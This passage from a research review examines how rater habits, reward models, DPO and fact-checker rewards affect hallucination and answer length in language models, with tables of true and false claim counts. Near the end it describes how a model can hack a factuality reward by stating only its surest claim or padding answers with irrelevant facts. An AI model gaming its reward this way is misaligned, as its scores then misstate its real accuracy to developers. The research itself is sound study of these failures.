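Here *t* is the true value, *m* is the midpoint of the range and *g* is its width. The model adds a penalty that grows with *g*, because a wide range tells the listener less. A lower total is better. The table uses ln(*g*) as a simple illustration of the penalty and includes two more estimates that Yaniv and Foster discuss.

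| Estimate | Contains 159? | Width | Normalized error | Error plus ln(width) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 to 150 | No | 10 | 1.40 | 3.7 |
| 120 to 140 | No | 20 | 1.45 | 4.4 |
| 50 to 300 | Yes | 250 | 0.06 | 5.6 |
| 130 to 132 | No | 2 | 14.00 | 14.7 |

Yaniv and Foster's model predicts that people will choose 140 to 150 over 50 to 300. It doesn't always favor the narrower range, though, and 130 to 132 scores worst because it is so narrow and misses the true value by 27. Their model penalizes a near miss less than a wild one, while the rater model gives every false claim the same penalty, however wrong it is.

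An earlier experiment is closer to the choice between two assistants. In *Judgement, Graininess and Categories*, Yaniv and Foster (1990) asked people to imagine being a senator who gets quick estimates from two aides and later compares them with the truth. One aide estimated that the federal government spent $20 to $40 billion on education in 1987, and the other estimated $18 to $20 billion. The actual amount was $22.5 billion. Respondents said which aide they would rather consult in future, and the model predicted their choices, though this short report gives no percentages.

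These experiments are the best evidence that people knowingly accept errors in exchange for information, but they apply to only some of the errors in a long answer. An estimate of 140 to 150 is nine short of the truth but still gives a good idea of the size of the United Nations, and a biography that gets a year of birth wrong by one is still useful too. An invented prize isn't close to anything true. The alternative answer, 50 to 300, was also nearly worthless, since almost anyone could have guessed it. A short, correct biography tells the reader a good deal, so the reader loses less when detail is given up to avoid errors. The respondents also had nothing to lose from a wrong answer. People would probably still forgive a slightly wrong date in a chatbot's answer if they knew about it, but there is little reason to think they would forgive an invented film.

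Yaniv and Foster also point out that the rewards for being informative and for being accurate come at different times, because a listener can tell at once that an estimate is precise but often finds out only later whether it was right. People rating a chatbot's answer usually record their choice before they could learn whether it is right, so even raters who would eventually mind an error can reward it.

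People who give estimates also seem to favour informative answers. When Yaniv and Foster asked 43 people for ranges that they were 95% sure contained the right answer, only 43% of the ranges did. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people who knew little about a question often gave a more precise answer than their own confidence justified, though some said "don't know" when that was an option. Raters and speakers with these habits would produce training data that favours a precise guess over an honest vague answer, even if they all meant to be truthful.

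### Raters with time, sources and a reason to look

Programmers can check some answers by running the code, so they are useful for studying raters who are better able to check. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) compared answers from the free version of ChatGPT with the accepted answers on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The researchers labelled ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions sentence by sentence and found that 52% of the answers contained incorrect information and 77% contained redundant, irrelevant or unnecessary material. ChatGPT's answers averaged 266 tokens, compared with 214 for the human ones.

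They then gave 12 people with programming experience, most of them students, 20 minutes to compare pairs of answers to up to eight questions. The researchers made the formatting identical and randomised the order. Participants could search the web, read documentation and run the code, but they couldn't look at Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. They rated each answer's correctness and quality and said which they preferred. On average they got through five questions, spending about four minutes on each pair.

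The programmers overlooked the misinformation in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time. They caught errors far more often than Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers did, although the two studies measured detection differently and used different kinds of text. The programmers also preferred the human answer about 65% of the time. Asked why they sometimes preferred a wrong answer from ChatGPT, they mentioned its comprehensiveness and well-organised language.

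As the checking explanation predicts, people with time, sources and some expertise found most of the errors and usually picked the human answer. This doesn't prove the explanation, because ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions. Someone who always chose the correct answer, and picked ChatGPT whenever both were correct, would choose ChatGPT on three of the eight questions, or 38%. Participants chose it 35% of the time overall, which is compatible with raters who care only about correctness, but also with raters who missed some errors, knowingly accepted others and sometimes preferred the human answer for its brevity. The percentages don't show how often participants spotted an error and still preferred the answer that contained it, which one would need to know to measure a taste for detail.

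The sample was also small, with twelve people comparing about five pairs each. They chose ChatGPT's answer in about 21 of around 60 comparisons. Kabir and colleagues had no group who judged the same answers without time or tools to check them, so the effect of checking remains uncertain.

In *An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance* (2023), developers preferred ChatGPT's answer to the one on Stack Overflow in 203 of 300 ratings, or 68%, compared with 35% in the study by Kabir and colleagues. The preference was strongest, at 83%, when the person asking wanted help understanding something. Developers also rated ChatGPT's answers more informative in most cases. The two studies had different participants and questions, and probably different shares of wrong answers, so we can't attribute the gap to checking. It does show that Kabir and colleagues' study alone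 isn't enough to establish what programmers prefer in general.

Hosking and colleagues studied whether raters score answers differently when they think about errors first. In their first experiment, two groups scored answers from 1 to 5, but one group marked the errors before scoring. The correlation between errors and scores was stronger in that group for almost every error category, which the researchers call a priming effect.

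If so, raters ordinarily give factual errors little weight partly because nobody has asked them to think about accuracy, and a developer could change that by changing the instructions. In that case, preference data would not reflect a fixed taste for detail.

The stronger correlations have another possible explanation. In the primed group, the same person marked the errors and gave the score. Someone who thinks an answer is bad may both mark more errors and score it lower, as the misplaced answers suggest. In the other group, people other than the scorers marked the errors, so the marks would match the scores less well even if priming had no effect. To separate the two explanations, Hosking and colleagues would have needed to compare both groups' scores with an independent count of errors, such as their own.

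Priming also changed the average scores very little. The largest change among the four models and the human-written reference answers was the open model Falcon 40B's drop of 0.13 points on the five-point scale, from 3.79 to 3.66. That put it behind another open model, MPT 30B, instead of slightly ahead. Such small changes are about what one would expect if raters looked for errors and found only a few.

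More detailed instructions don't necessarily help, even when the raters are specialists. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising attorneys judged documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written for 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. They either compared two documents and said which was better overall, or scored each document against a detailed checklist that could subtract points for hallucinations. The overall comparisons matched the intended order 67% of the time, compared with 54% for the checklists, and took less than half as long.

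Yang and colleagues varied the documents' overall quality without planting false claims, so their result doesn't show that attorneys ignore hallucinations. But it suggests that rating separate aspects of quality can lose information that experts use when they judge a document as a whole. Wu and Aji had similar trouble with crowd workers, who rated the wrong answers as more accurate even when asked specifically about accuracy.

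## Training experiments: what preference training does to length and false claims

Raters' choices affect hallucination only after a developer trains a model on them. Researchers have often compared a model's answers before and after preference training, but most measured only the answers' length and which one a judge preferred, and few counted true and false claims.

### Length and the reward score

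Singhal and colleagues trained reward models on WebGPT, Stack and RLCD, then ran reinforcement learning against each one, starting from supervised versions of Llama 7B. They collected answers to 500 prompts per dataset before and after reinforcement learning. Reward scores and answer lengths both rose on all three datasets.

To find out how much of the higher reward came from length, they sorted the answers into bands 20 tokens wide. Answers in the same band are about equally long, so any gain the trained model makes within a band must come from something else. They averaged these gains, giving more weight to bands with more answers, and divided the average by the total gain to get the share that didn't come from length.

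| Dataset | Average length before (tokens) | Average length after (tokens) | Total reward gain | Gain at equal length | Share of gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the model's extra reward came from longer answers. The 2% not due to length is imprecise, because the average length had more than doubled and few length bands contained answers from both models. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the training with a drift penalty three times as strong, which kept the WebGPT answers to 120 tokens. The share not due to length was then 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD. Stack's share is probably the highest partly because its answers had little room to grow. The researchers cut answers off at about 256 tokens, and the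 supervised model was already writing 203.

Reinforcement learning doesn't lengthen answers by itself. When the team trained a model on a harmlessness reward that tended to be lower for longer answers, the model's answers did not get longer.

DPO lengthens answers too. On the same data, it raised the average length from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), ordinary DPO doubled the average length, although the preferences in both of the paper's datasets only slightly favoured longer answers. The resulting answers were far longer than those in the training data. This fits the earlier finding that a reward model can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong one. In *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), a version of DPO that separates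 the preference for length from other preferences produced answers 10% to 40% shorter than ordinary DPO did.

Answer length also depends on how the preferred answer in each training pair is chosen. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained on pairs where GPT-4o picked the preferred answer wrote about 200 characters more per answer than a model trained on pairs where the larger model's answer was treated as the preferred one.

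### A reward that measures only length

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with a formula that ignores the content of the answer:

reward = 1 − |*len* / *L* − 1|

Here *len* is the answer's length in tokens and *L* is the target length, set to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer of exactly *L* tokens scores 1, and the score falls as the answer gets shorter or longer than *L*. A 100-token answer on WebGPT scores 1 − |100/156 − 1| = 0.64.

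They compared each trained model with its supervised starting point. The judges were 12 simulated raters, OpenAI models prompted to choose between two answers as people would. The table gives the share of comparisons that each trained model won, with the average length of its answers in brackets. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 58% (230 tokens) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
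| Length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no drift penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| No further training, longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward did about as well as reward models trained on tens of thousands of choices. But length alone doesn't explain its success. On WebGPT, the length-only model wrote 18 tokens more than the starting model and won 56% of the time. Picking the longest of eight ordinary answers gave 141-token answers and won 48% of the time.

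Singhal and colleagues suspect that the drift penalty makes the difference. A model can write longer answers by repeating itself, but the penalty discourages this because the supervised model would rarely write such text. Describing things more fully may be the way to reach the target length with the smallest penalty. If so, a developer who rewards only length can get a more detailed model, even though the reward doesn't depend on whether the details are true.

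This experiment can't show whether answers became less accurate, because nobody checked their facts. The simulated judges may also prefer longer answers, as GPT-4 did up to about 700 words in tests by Hu and colleagues. A win rate also may not reflect a change in the number of errors. Before reinforcement learning on the learned reward, the WebGPT model answered paper cups and plastic cups when asked which mixture a strong magnet would separate. Afterward it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, but continued for more than a hundred words. Its additions included the false claim that a magnetic force between the two metals makes them separate, when the magnet simply attracts the iron. A judge would be right to prefer the second answer, even though it contains a new error.

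### Counting true and false facts

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) did check the facts in *FLAME*. They trained Meta's pretrained model Llama 2 70B on 3,200 prompts with human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public collection. The resulting supervised model wrote four answers to each of about 20,000 new prompts and scored its own answers from 1 to 5. The researchers paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt, which gave about 18,500 pairs for DPO.

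The researchers ran Min and colleagues' fact-checker on biographies of the 183 people Min and colleagues used, and on answers to 241 fact-based requests from a general test of assistants (Alpaca Fact) and 141 requests that need knowledge (FAVA). The table gives the average number of facts per answer before and after DPO. The last column is the share of the net increase that was correct, which for biographies is 3.5 / (3.5 + 8.2).

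| Test | Correct before | False before | Correct after | False after | Correct share of the added facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 21.1 | 26.8 | 24.6 | 35.0 | 30% |
| Alpaca Fact | 16.7 | 29.0 | 22.9 | 34.6 | 53% |
| FAVA | 21.2 | 25.8 | 28.1 | 26.8 | 87% |

Preference training raised the level of detail and the number of false facts on all three tests. These increases are net, because the trained model writes a new answer and may drop some of the old facts. In biographies, more than two of every three added facts were false. For a reader who could see every error, the additions to the biographies would be worthwhile only if a false fact did less than 0.43 times as much harm as a true fact did good. For FAVA, they would be worthwhile even if a false fact did up to 6.9 times as much harm as a true fact did good.

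The supervised model's biography of Marianne McAndrew, a little-known American actress, was a short paragraph. After DPO the model wrote ten numbered points, which added two marriages, two children and a guest role on *Mission: Impossible*. Lin and colleagues found many wrong facts in this longer version. All their models wrote detailed and mostly correct biographies of the well-known Korean actor Ji Sung.

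FActScore, which is factual precision averaged over answers, fell from 44.7% to 42.3% on biographies and from 54.4% to 52.9% on FAVA, but rose from 38.6% to 41.6% on Alpaca Fact. Two of these changes occurred because added facts raise precision when they are more accurate than the existing facts and lower it when they are less accurate. In biographies, 44% of all facts were correct before DPO, but only 30% of the added ones were. On Alpaca Fact, 37% of all facts were correct before DPO, and 53% of the added ones were.

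The same reasoning would predict a rise on FAVA, where 45% of facts were correct before and 87% of the added ones were. The likely explanation for the fall is that FActScore works out the share for each answer and then averages the shares, so a short answer counts as much as a long one. Lin and colleagues don't discuss this, but a made-up example with two answers shows how it can happen:

| | Short answer, correct facts | Long answer, correct facts | Average of the two shares | Share of all facts together |
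|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 of 4 | 20 of 50 | 70% | 44% |
| After | 8 of 10 | 28 of 58 | 64% | 53% |

Here 12 of the 14 added facts are correct, about the same share as in FAVA. The average still falls because the short answer, which had no errors before, now has two. Both figures are correct, but the average measures accuracy per answer and the pooled share measures it per fact.

The biography results are the most reliable of the three, because Min and colleagues designed their checker for biographies. On general requests, it can count remarks that aren't factual as claims, a problem Song and colleagues described. Lin and colleagues give the example of "Of course". Some of the roughly 29 false facts per answer on Alpaca Fact may be such remarks. Lin and colleagues ran each version once and give no margins of error, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

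### A model that rates itself

The model itself did the rating in this experiment, so the results don't directly show what human raters reward. Lin and colleagues chose this method because it needs neither people nor a stronger model. The model was instructed to award points for relevance, for covering a substantial part of the question, for answering directly and comprehensively, and for expert knowledge without irrelevant material. There was no separate point for accuracy and no deduction for false statements. The model was also instructed to use "web search knowledge as necessary", although this scoring step included no search.

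In the rater model's terms, *b* was low because the instructions rewarded added claims and set little or no penalty for errors. The chance of catching an error, *d*, was probably also low, because a model that invents a marriage for an actress is unlikely to have the information to reject it. The experiment therefore fits the preference explanation and the checking explanation equally well. It does show that a rater that favors detail and has no fact-checker can produce the predicted result in a real language model.

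Llama 2 Chat 70B, which Meta built from the same pretrained model using RLHF, provides some evidence on human feedback. It wrote 23.4 correct and 43.6 false facts per biography, which is 2.3 more correct and 16.8 more false than Lin and colleagues' supervised model. Its answers also beat those of their DPO model 66% of the time on general requests, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. But Meta used different supervised data as well as different preferences, so this comparison can't show that human raters caused the extra errors.

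### Training on facts the model does not know

The extra false facts could have another cause. The training text may contain facts that the model did not learn in pretraining. A model trained to produce such text may learn to make specific statements whether or not it has the knowledge to support them. This could happen even if no rater preferred detail.

Lin and colleagues tested this idea in a pilot study with the smaller Llama 2 7B, on biography writing alone. They generated ten biographies for each of 495 people, one set from the model's own knowledge and another with Wikipedia passages added to the prompt. The second set was much more accurate. They then trained the model on one set or the other and tested it, without Wikipedia, on the usual 183 people.

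| Model | Correct facts | False facts | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, writing unaided | 14.4 | 22.0 | 39.1% |
| Pretrained, writing with Wikipedia passages | 18.6 | 15.9 | 55.4% |
| Supervised training on the unaided biographies | 13.4 | 21.8 | 37.9% |
| Supervised training on the Wikipedia-aided biographies | 13.5 | 23.7 | 35.7% |
| DPO with aided biographies as winners, unaided as losers | 12.7 | 34.9 | 23.5% |

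Training on more accurate text made the model less accurate. The drop was large with DPO but only two points with supervised training, which could be chance with 183 people. Every preferred response in the DPO data came from the more accurate source, yet the DPO model wrote over 11 more false facts per biography than the model given supervised training on the same text.

The DPO result is hard to attribute to a reward for detail. For people in the test set, the Wikipedia-aided model wrote about 35 facts per biography and the unaided one about 36, so the preferred biographies in the training pairs probably did not contain more facts than the rejected ones. After DPO, the model wrote nearly 48 facts per biography. The preferred biographies may have been more specific, with more exact dates and titles, and the model could imitate that without having the facts.

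Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) give a more general explanation in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. When a model is trained on questions it can't answer from what it has already learned, it can still reduce its training error by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. The researchers call such an answer a "blind guess" and predict that the model will make the same guess when a user asks about something else it hasn't learned.

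They tested the prediction by training two copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. For the first model, the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. For the second, they were always B or C. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's choices moved towards an even spread over the four letters, and the second model's moved towards B and C.

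Kang and colleagues trained a model on trivia questions, replacing the answers to unfamiliar ones with "I don't know". The model then gave that reply more often the less familiar a test question was. When they instead put the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions, the model gave the reply no more often on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. The first model had therefore not merely learned to decline more often.

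Reinforcement learning produced the same pattern. Models earned 2 points for a correct answer and lost 3 for a wrong one. When declining to answer also lost 3 points, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions, but a model trained with no penalty for declining learned to decline them. This agrees with Kalai and colleagues' argument that benchmarks reward guessing.

Reward models are also unreliable when they score claims about unfamiliar subjects. Kang and colleagues trained one on biographies and plot summaries written by GPT-3.5, with scores of 2 for each correct fact and −3 for each false one. It greatly overrated answers on subjects unfamiliar to Llama 2 7B. A second reward model, trained on answers written by Llama 2 7B itself, did not overrate such answers, because its training data usually gave them low scores. When each reward model was used for reinforcement learning, the two resulting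 language models wrote about the same number of true facts, but the one trained with the first reward model wrote many more false ones.

The scores in this experiment came from a fact-checker, so no taste for detail was involved. If the reward were exact, a claim would have to be more than 60% likely to be true to be worth including. The first reward model missed errors on obscure subjects, so the real threshold was lower there. So *d* was low where the language model knew least, as the theory section described for human raters.

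Other researchers have found more direct effects of training on unknown facts, in tests with short questions. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied only the share of training examples that contained new facts. The model learned these facts slowly, and its tendency to hallucinate rose in proportion as it learned them. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that training on new people quickly reduced accuracy on people the model had learned about earlier. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found that mixing in a small number of already-known examples late in training reduced hallucination.

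The effect also appears in long answers, but a recent attempt to reduce it had a drawback. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested the base model Qwen 3 4B on each claim in the Open Assistant answers by asking it several questions about the claim. They deleted the claims it could not recall consistently, which were about a fifth of those that required knowledge. The model wrote about 10 supported and 18 unsupported claims per biography after ordinary supervised training, and about 10 supported and 8 unsupported after training on the trimmed answers.

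The comparison makes the trimmed training look better than it is, because the model trained that way declined to write about 252 of the 500 people, while the ordinary model declined only four. Almost all the people the trimmed model refused to write about were ones the ordinary model had made things up about, so the trimmed model was left with easier subjects. It produced only half as many supported claims in total. Becker and colleagues also report the same effect on hallucination when they changed only the share of known claims in otherwise identical training data, which is better evidence that unknown facts matter.

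### Separating the two causes

Lin and colleagues also ran a version of their main experiment that helps separate the effect of rewarding detail from the effect of training on unfamiliar facts. In the supervised stage, they replaced the human answers to fact-based prompts with answers sampled from the pretrained model, which should contain few facts it doesn't know. They then ran the same kind of DPO as before, with the model rating its own answers. The next section covers the versions they trained with a fact-checker in the reward. The table gives the number of correct and false facts per biography.

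| Stage | Human answers throughout | Model's own answers to fact-based prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, shown five example biographies | 15.3 correct, 13.5 false | 15.3 correct, 13.5 false |
| After supervised training | 21.1 correct, 26.8 false | 19.9 correct, 19.5 false |
| After DPO | 24.6 correct, 35.0 false | 24.0 correct, 28.7 false |

Supervised training on human answers added 13.3 false facts, more than the 8.2 that DPO added later. That stage didn't use raters' preferences, so a reward for detail can't be the only reason assistants state false things. Replacing the human answers cut the increase to 6.0, which suggests that unfamiliar facts caused about half of the original increase. Part of the remainder may come from the change in format, since the five examples also showed the pretrained model how long a biography should be.

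DPO added 9.2 false facts in the version with the model's own answers, slightly more than in the other. In both versions, the model wrote both answers in every pair, so DPO introduced no outside facts. The false facts added at this stage therefore don't depend on new facts in the training text, and a reward for fuller answers explains them better. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the model got 30.5% correct after DPO and 30.8% before. This suggests that it had not become worse at recognising true statements, though a test of misconceptions is weak evidence about obscure biographies.

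The split between the stages is less certain for other models. Becker and colleagues replaced human answers in the same way when training Qwen 3 4B and found no improvement. Average precision on biographies was 33.4%, compared with 34.1% after ordinary training, and on a broader set of topics it was 74.4% with both methods. They point out that a model's own answers can contain false claims, and that training on those answers may reinforce the claims.

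The two causes also overlap. Some of the 20,000 prompts in the preference stage must have concerned subjects Llama 2 knew little about. If the rater preferred the fuller answers to those prompts, DPO taught the model to respond to unfamiliar subjects with detail, which is the kind of habit Kang and colleagues describe. A rater who preferred short or cautious answers would have taught the opposite habit. On this view, rewarding detail does the most damage on unfamiliar subjects, because it teaches the model to add detail when it has nothing reliable to add. Kang and colleagues studied models trained for a single task and note that most real questions are partly familiar, so their account may fit general assistants less well.

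Some of the damage from training doesn't involve detail. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, gave five pretrained models and their finished versions 22,267 trivia-style questions that one fact can answer. The finished versions answered 8 to 11 percentage points fewer correctly. They also gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers to which the model assigned an average probability of at least 95%.

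The finished models were more confident in general, which explains part of that rise. In Mistral 7B, for example, the number of correct answers at that confidence also grew, from 2,378 to 4,133. Different prompt formats explain some of the rise too, but when both versions of a model used the same plain format, the finished one still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors. The team then changed DPO to limit how far training can widen the gap between the winner and the loser. After several passes through the data, this cut confident errors in Mistral 7B by up to 35% compared with ordinary DPO. Preference training can therefore make a model surer of wrong answers even when the model has no room to add claims.

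Fully separating the effect of rewarding detail from the effect of training on unknown facts would take four versions of one model. The reward would either favour detail or ignore it, and the training answers would either include unknown facts or contain only known ones. Researchers would also need to compare the versions at the same number of claims. None of these experiments did this. Lin and colleagues came closest, but they never removed the reward for detail while keeping the rest of preference training the same.

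## Training experiments with a fact-checker in the reward

When Llama 2 rated its own answers during preference training, its biographies gained more false facts than true ones, because the reward did not distinguish between them. An automatic fact-checker can add that distinction. If raters reward detailed answers only because they miss the errors, a model trained with a fact-checker should make fewer false claims without its answers becoming worse for people.

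Some loss of detail is compatible with the checking explanation, unless the model knows exactly which of its claims are false. In the theory section's example, a strict rater who had been missing half the errors gets three claims instead of four once a tool catches them all. The shorter answer has 0.4 fewer false claims and 0.6 fewer true ones, and this rater is better off with it. It is more useful to measure how many true claims a model loses for each false one removed, and whether readers who know about the errors prefer the result.

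### Rewarding accuracy alone

Lin and colleagues built a checker from two small language models. One splits an answer into facts, and the other decides whether ten passages retrieved from Wikipedia support each fact. The score, called factual precision, is the share of facts judged to be supported. The checker is rough, and its ranking of a set of answers by number of errors had a correlation of 0.34 with a ranking based on human annotations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

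They first tried this kind of reward on biographies alone. In a further version of their pilot study, they used DPO to train Llama 2 7B on pairs of its own biographies, with the one that had the higher FActScore as the preferred answer. Its test biographies then contained 15.4 true and 20.7 false facts, compared with 13.4 and 21.8 after supervised training on its own biographies. Accuracy and detail both improved slightly.

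A general assistant also has to write stories and explain how to wrap a present, so Lin and colleagues had Llama 2 70B decide which prompts needed facts. The model wrote four answers to each of those prompts, and the most and least accurate became a training pair. The researchers discarded pairs whose ratings for general quality differed by more than half a point out of five, so that the remaining 3,315 pairs mostly taught accuracy. The table compares this training with ordinary preference training, which used 18,454 pairs. For the win rates, GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers to 805 general requests with those of the model that had ordinary preference training.

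| Training after the supervised stage | True facts per biography | False facts per biography | Biography length (supervised model = 100) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1 | 26.8 | 100 | 27.1% |
| Ordinary preferences | 24.6 | 35.0 | 122 | 50% |
| Accuracy only | 19.8 | 23.9 | 95 | 40.8% |
| Both | 23.7 | 30.3 | 114 | 51.7% |

The model trained only on accuracy wrote 11.1 fewer false facts per biography than the one trained on ordinary preferences, but also 4.8 fewer true ones. A reader who could see every error would prefer its biographies if a false fact did more than 0.43 times as much harm as a true fact did good. The thresholds on the other two tests, Alpaca Fact and FAVA, were 0.35 and 0.74, so a reader who gave false and true facts equal weight would prefer the accuracy-trained model on all three.

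GPT-4 Turbo still preferred the model with ordinary preference training over the one trained on accuracy alone in 59% of comparisons. This is weaker evidence of a conflict between accuracy and helpfulness than it seems, because only 241 of the 805 requests needed facts, and the accuracy pairs taught the model little about the others. Training on accuracy alone also raised the win rate from the supervised model's 27.1% to 40.8%, a smaller gain than ordinary preference training produced.

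### Combining accuracy with other preferences

When Lin and colleagues drew training pairs equally from both sets, the win rate was 51.7%, and the model wrote 4.7 fewer false facts and 0.9 fewer true ones per biography than after ordinary training. Their full method, FLAME, also changes the supervised stage by replacing human answers to factual prompts with the model's own. It produced 25.9 true and 28.5 false facts per biography, 1.3 more true facts and 6.5 fewer false ones than ordinary training at every stage. Its win rate was 51.2%, so the judge did not rate its answers worse.

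Most of the reduction in false facts came without the checker. With the changed supervised stage followed by ordinary preference training, the model wrote 24.0 true and 28.7 false facts. Adding the accuracy pairs removed only 0.2 false facts and added 1.9 true ones. On Alpaca Fact, the pairs removed 3.3 false facts and added 2.5 true ones. On FAVA, they added 3.6 true facts and left the number of false ones about the same. The team ran each version once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the accuracy pairs made the combined model's answers less detailed.

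FLAME seems to have learned to adjust the length of its answers to the subject. It wrote a fairly short biography of Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actress about whom the ordinary model had made many mistakes, but a long one of the well-known actor Ji Sung. The rater model predicts this difference when a better-informed reward raises the threshold, because a higher threshold excludes more claims on obscure subjects.

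The result depended on the details of the checker. To keep remarks such as "Of course" from counting as claims, the team tried scoring only the sentences that the model considered factual. The number of false facts per biography rose from 30.3 to 36.8, probably because the model often misjudged which sentences were factual. FLAME's biographies also remained less accurate (a FActScore of 47.9%) than those the pretrained model wrote from five examples (53.1%). Lin and colleagues are uncertain whether accuracy and helpfulness would conflict in training at the scale companies use.

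### Why a precision reward can produce thin answers

Huang and Chen pointed out that a model can score very high on precision by stating only the claim it is surest of. Chen and colleagues count this among several ways to hack a factuality reward. With DPO, the more accurate answer in a pair is often shorter because it leaves out false statements, so a model can learn to be brief instead of accurate. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues used only pairs whose lengths differed by no more than about 10%.

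Their main method was online reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new answers throughout training and the checker scores each one. The reward is

reward = *S* / (1 + *T*) + *w*₁ log(1 + *S*) + *w*₂ *J*

*S* and *T* are again the numbers of supported claims and of all claims, counted by the faster version of VeriScore. The second term rewards detail, and the logarithm makes each further claim worth less than the one before. *J* is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to the original model's answer and 0 otherwise, which is meant to keep answers relevant. An answer in the wrong format scores −1 whatever it contains.

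The 1 in the first denominator avoids division by zero when an answer has no claims, but it also rewards detail. At a precision of 80%, an answer with five claims scores 4/6, or 0.67, and one with twenty scores 16/21, or 0.76. The advantage fades with length, since a hundred claims would score only 0.79. Adding a claim that has a probability *p* of being supported raises this term on average when

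(*S* + *p*) / (*T* + 2) > *S* / (*T* + 1), which simplifies to *p* > *S* / (*T* + 1)

So adding a claim raises the expected score only if the claim's chance of being correct is higher than the answer's current score. That threshold is 0.67 for the five-claim answer and 0.76 for the twenty-claim one. Under plain precision, it would be 0.8 for both.

The next table gives the average score under three versions of the reward for the six claims from the theory section, whose probabilities of being true are 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The scores assume a perfect checker, independent errors, natural logarithms and a model that states its surest claims first.

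| Claims made | *S* / *T* | *S* / (1 + *T*) | *S* / (1 + *T*) + 0.1 log(1 + *S*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.95** | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.88 | **0.66** | 0.791 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.65 | **0.793** |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

With plain precision, a single claim scores highest. Adding 1 to the denominator makes three claims best, and a detail weight of 0.1 makes four claims best by a tiny margin. All three columns use the same checker. A developer who adds a checker to the reward therefore still has to decide how much detail is worth an error, and choosing a formula makes that decision even if the developer doesn't intend it.

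### What happened when the terms changed

Chen and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained it to reason before answering. They first fine-tuned it on its own most accurate answers to 3,000 prompts, then ran reinforcement learning on 4,000 more. The table gives averages over six tests of long answers. The win rate is against the original model, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Terms in the reward | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Precision | Win rate |
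|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.5 | 22.1 | 45.0% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 30.0 | 10.1 | 69.7% | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail (*w*₁ = 0.01) | 38.3 | 10.5 | 74.5% | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance (*w*₂ = 0.1) | 29.0 | 10.8 | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| All three (*w*₁ = 0.01, *w*₂ = 0.1) | 32.8 | 12.8 | 67.1% | 51.8% |
| All three (*w*₁ = 0.1, *w*₂ = 0.1) | 44.2 | 17.0 | 67.0% | 45.7% |

In this test, rewarding accuracy alone didn't make the answers less detailed. The trained model made 28% more supported claims than the original and fewer than half as many unsupported ones. The 1 in the denominator may have helped, although the researchers didn't test a version without it. The fine-tuning stage did cut the average number of supported claims to 17.5, but reinforcement learning raised it again.

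The problem was that answers included irrelevant facts. Asked who Leon Wildes is, a model from an early experiment answered that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Such an answer scores well on accuracy and detail. Adding the detail term made this worse, and the win rate fell to 36.9% even though the answers had more supported claims and higher precision than before. GPT-4o therefore doesn't favor verified detail when it is irrelevant, which fits Hu and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 marked down answers padded with unrelated information.

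The version with accuracy and relevance terms became the main model. Its precision was 23.1 points higher than the original model's, and it made 23% more supported claims. On biographies, precision rose from 25.9% to 47.1% and supported claims from 10.3 to 14.8. This is the strongest published evidence that a checker can cut false claims without reducing detail or lowering the judge's opinion of the answers. Developers can also get more detail by raising *w*₁. With the relevance term in place, raising it from 0 to 0.1 added 15.2 supported and 6.2 unsupported claims, or about five supported for every two unsupported.

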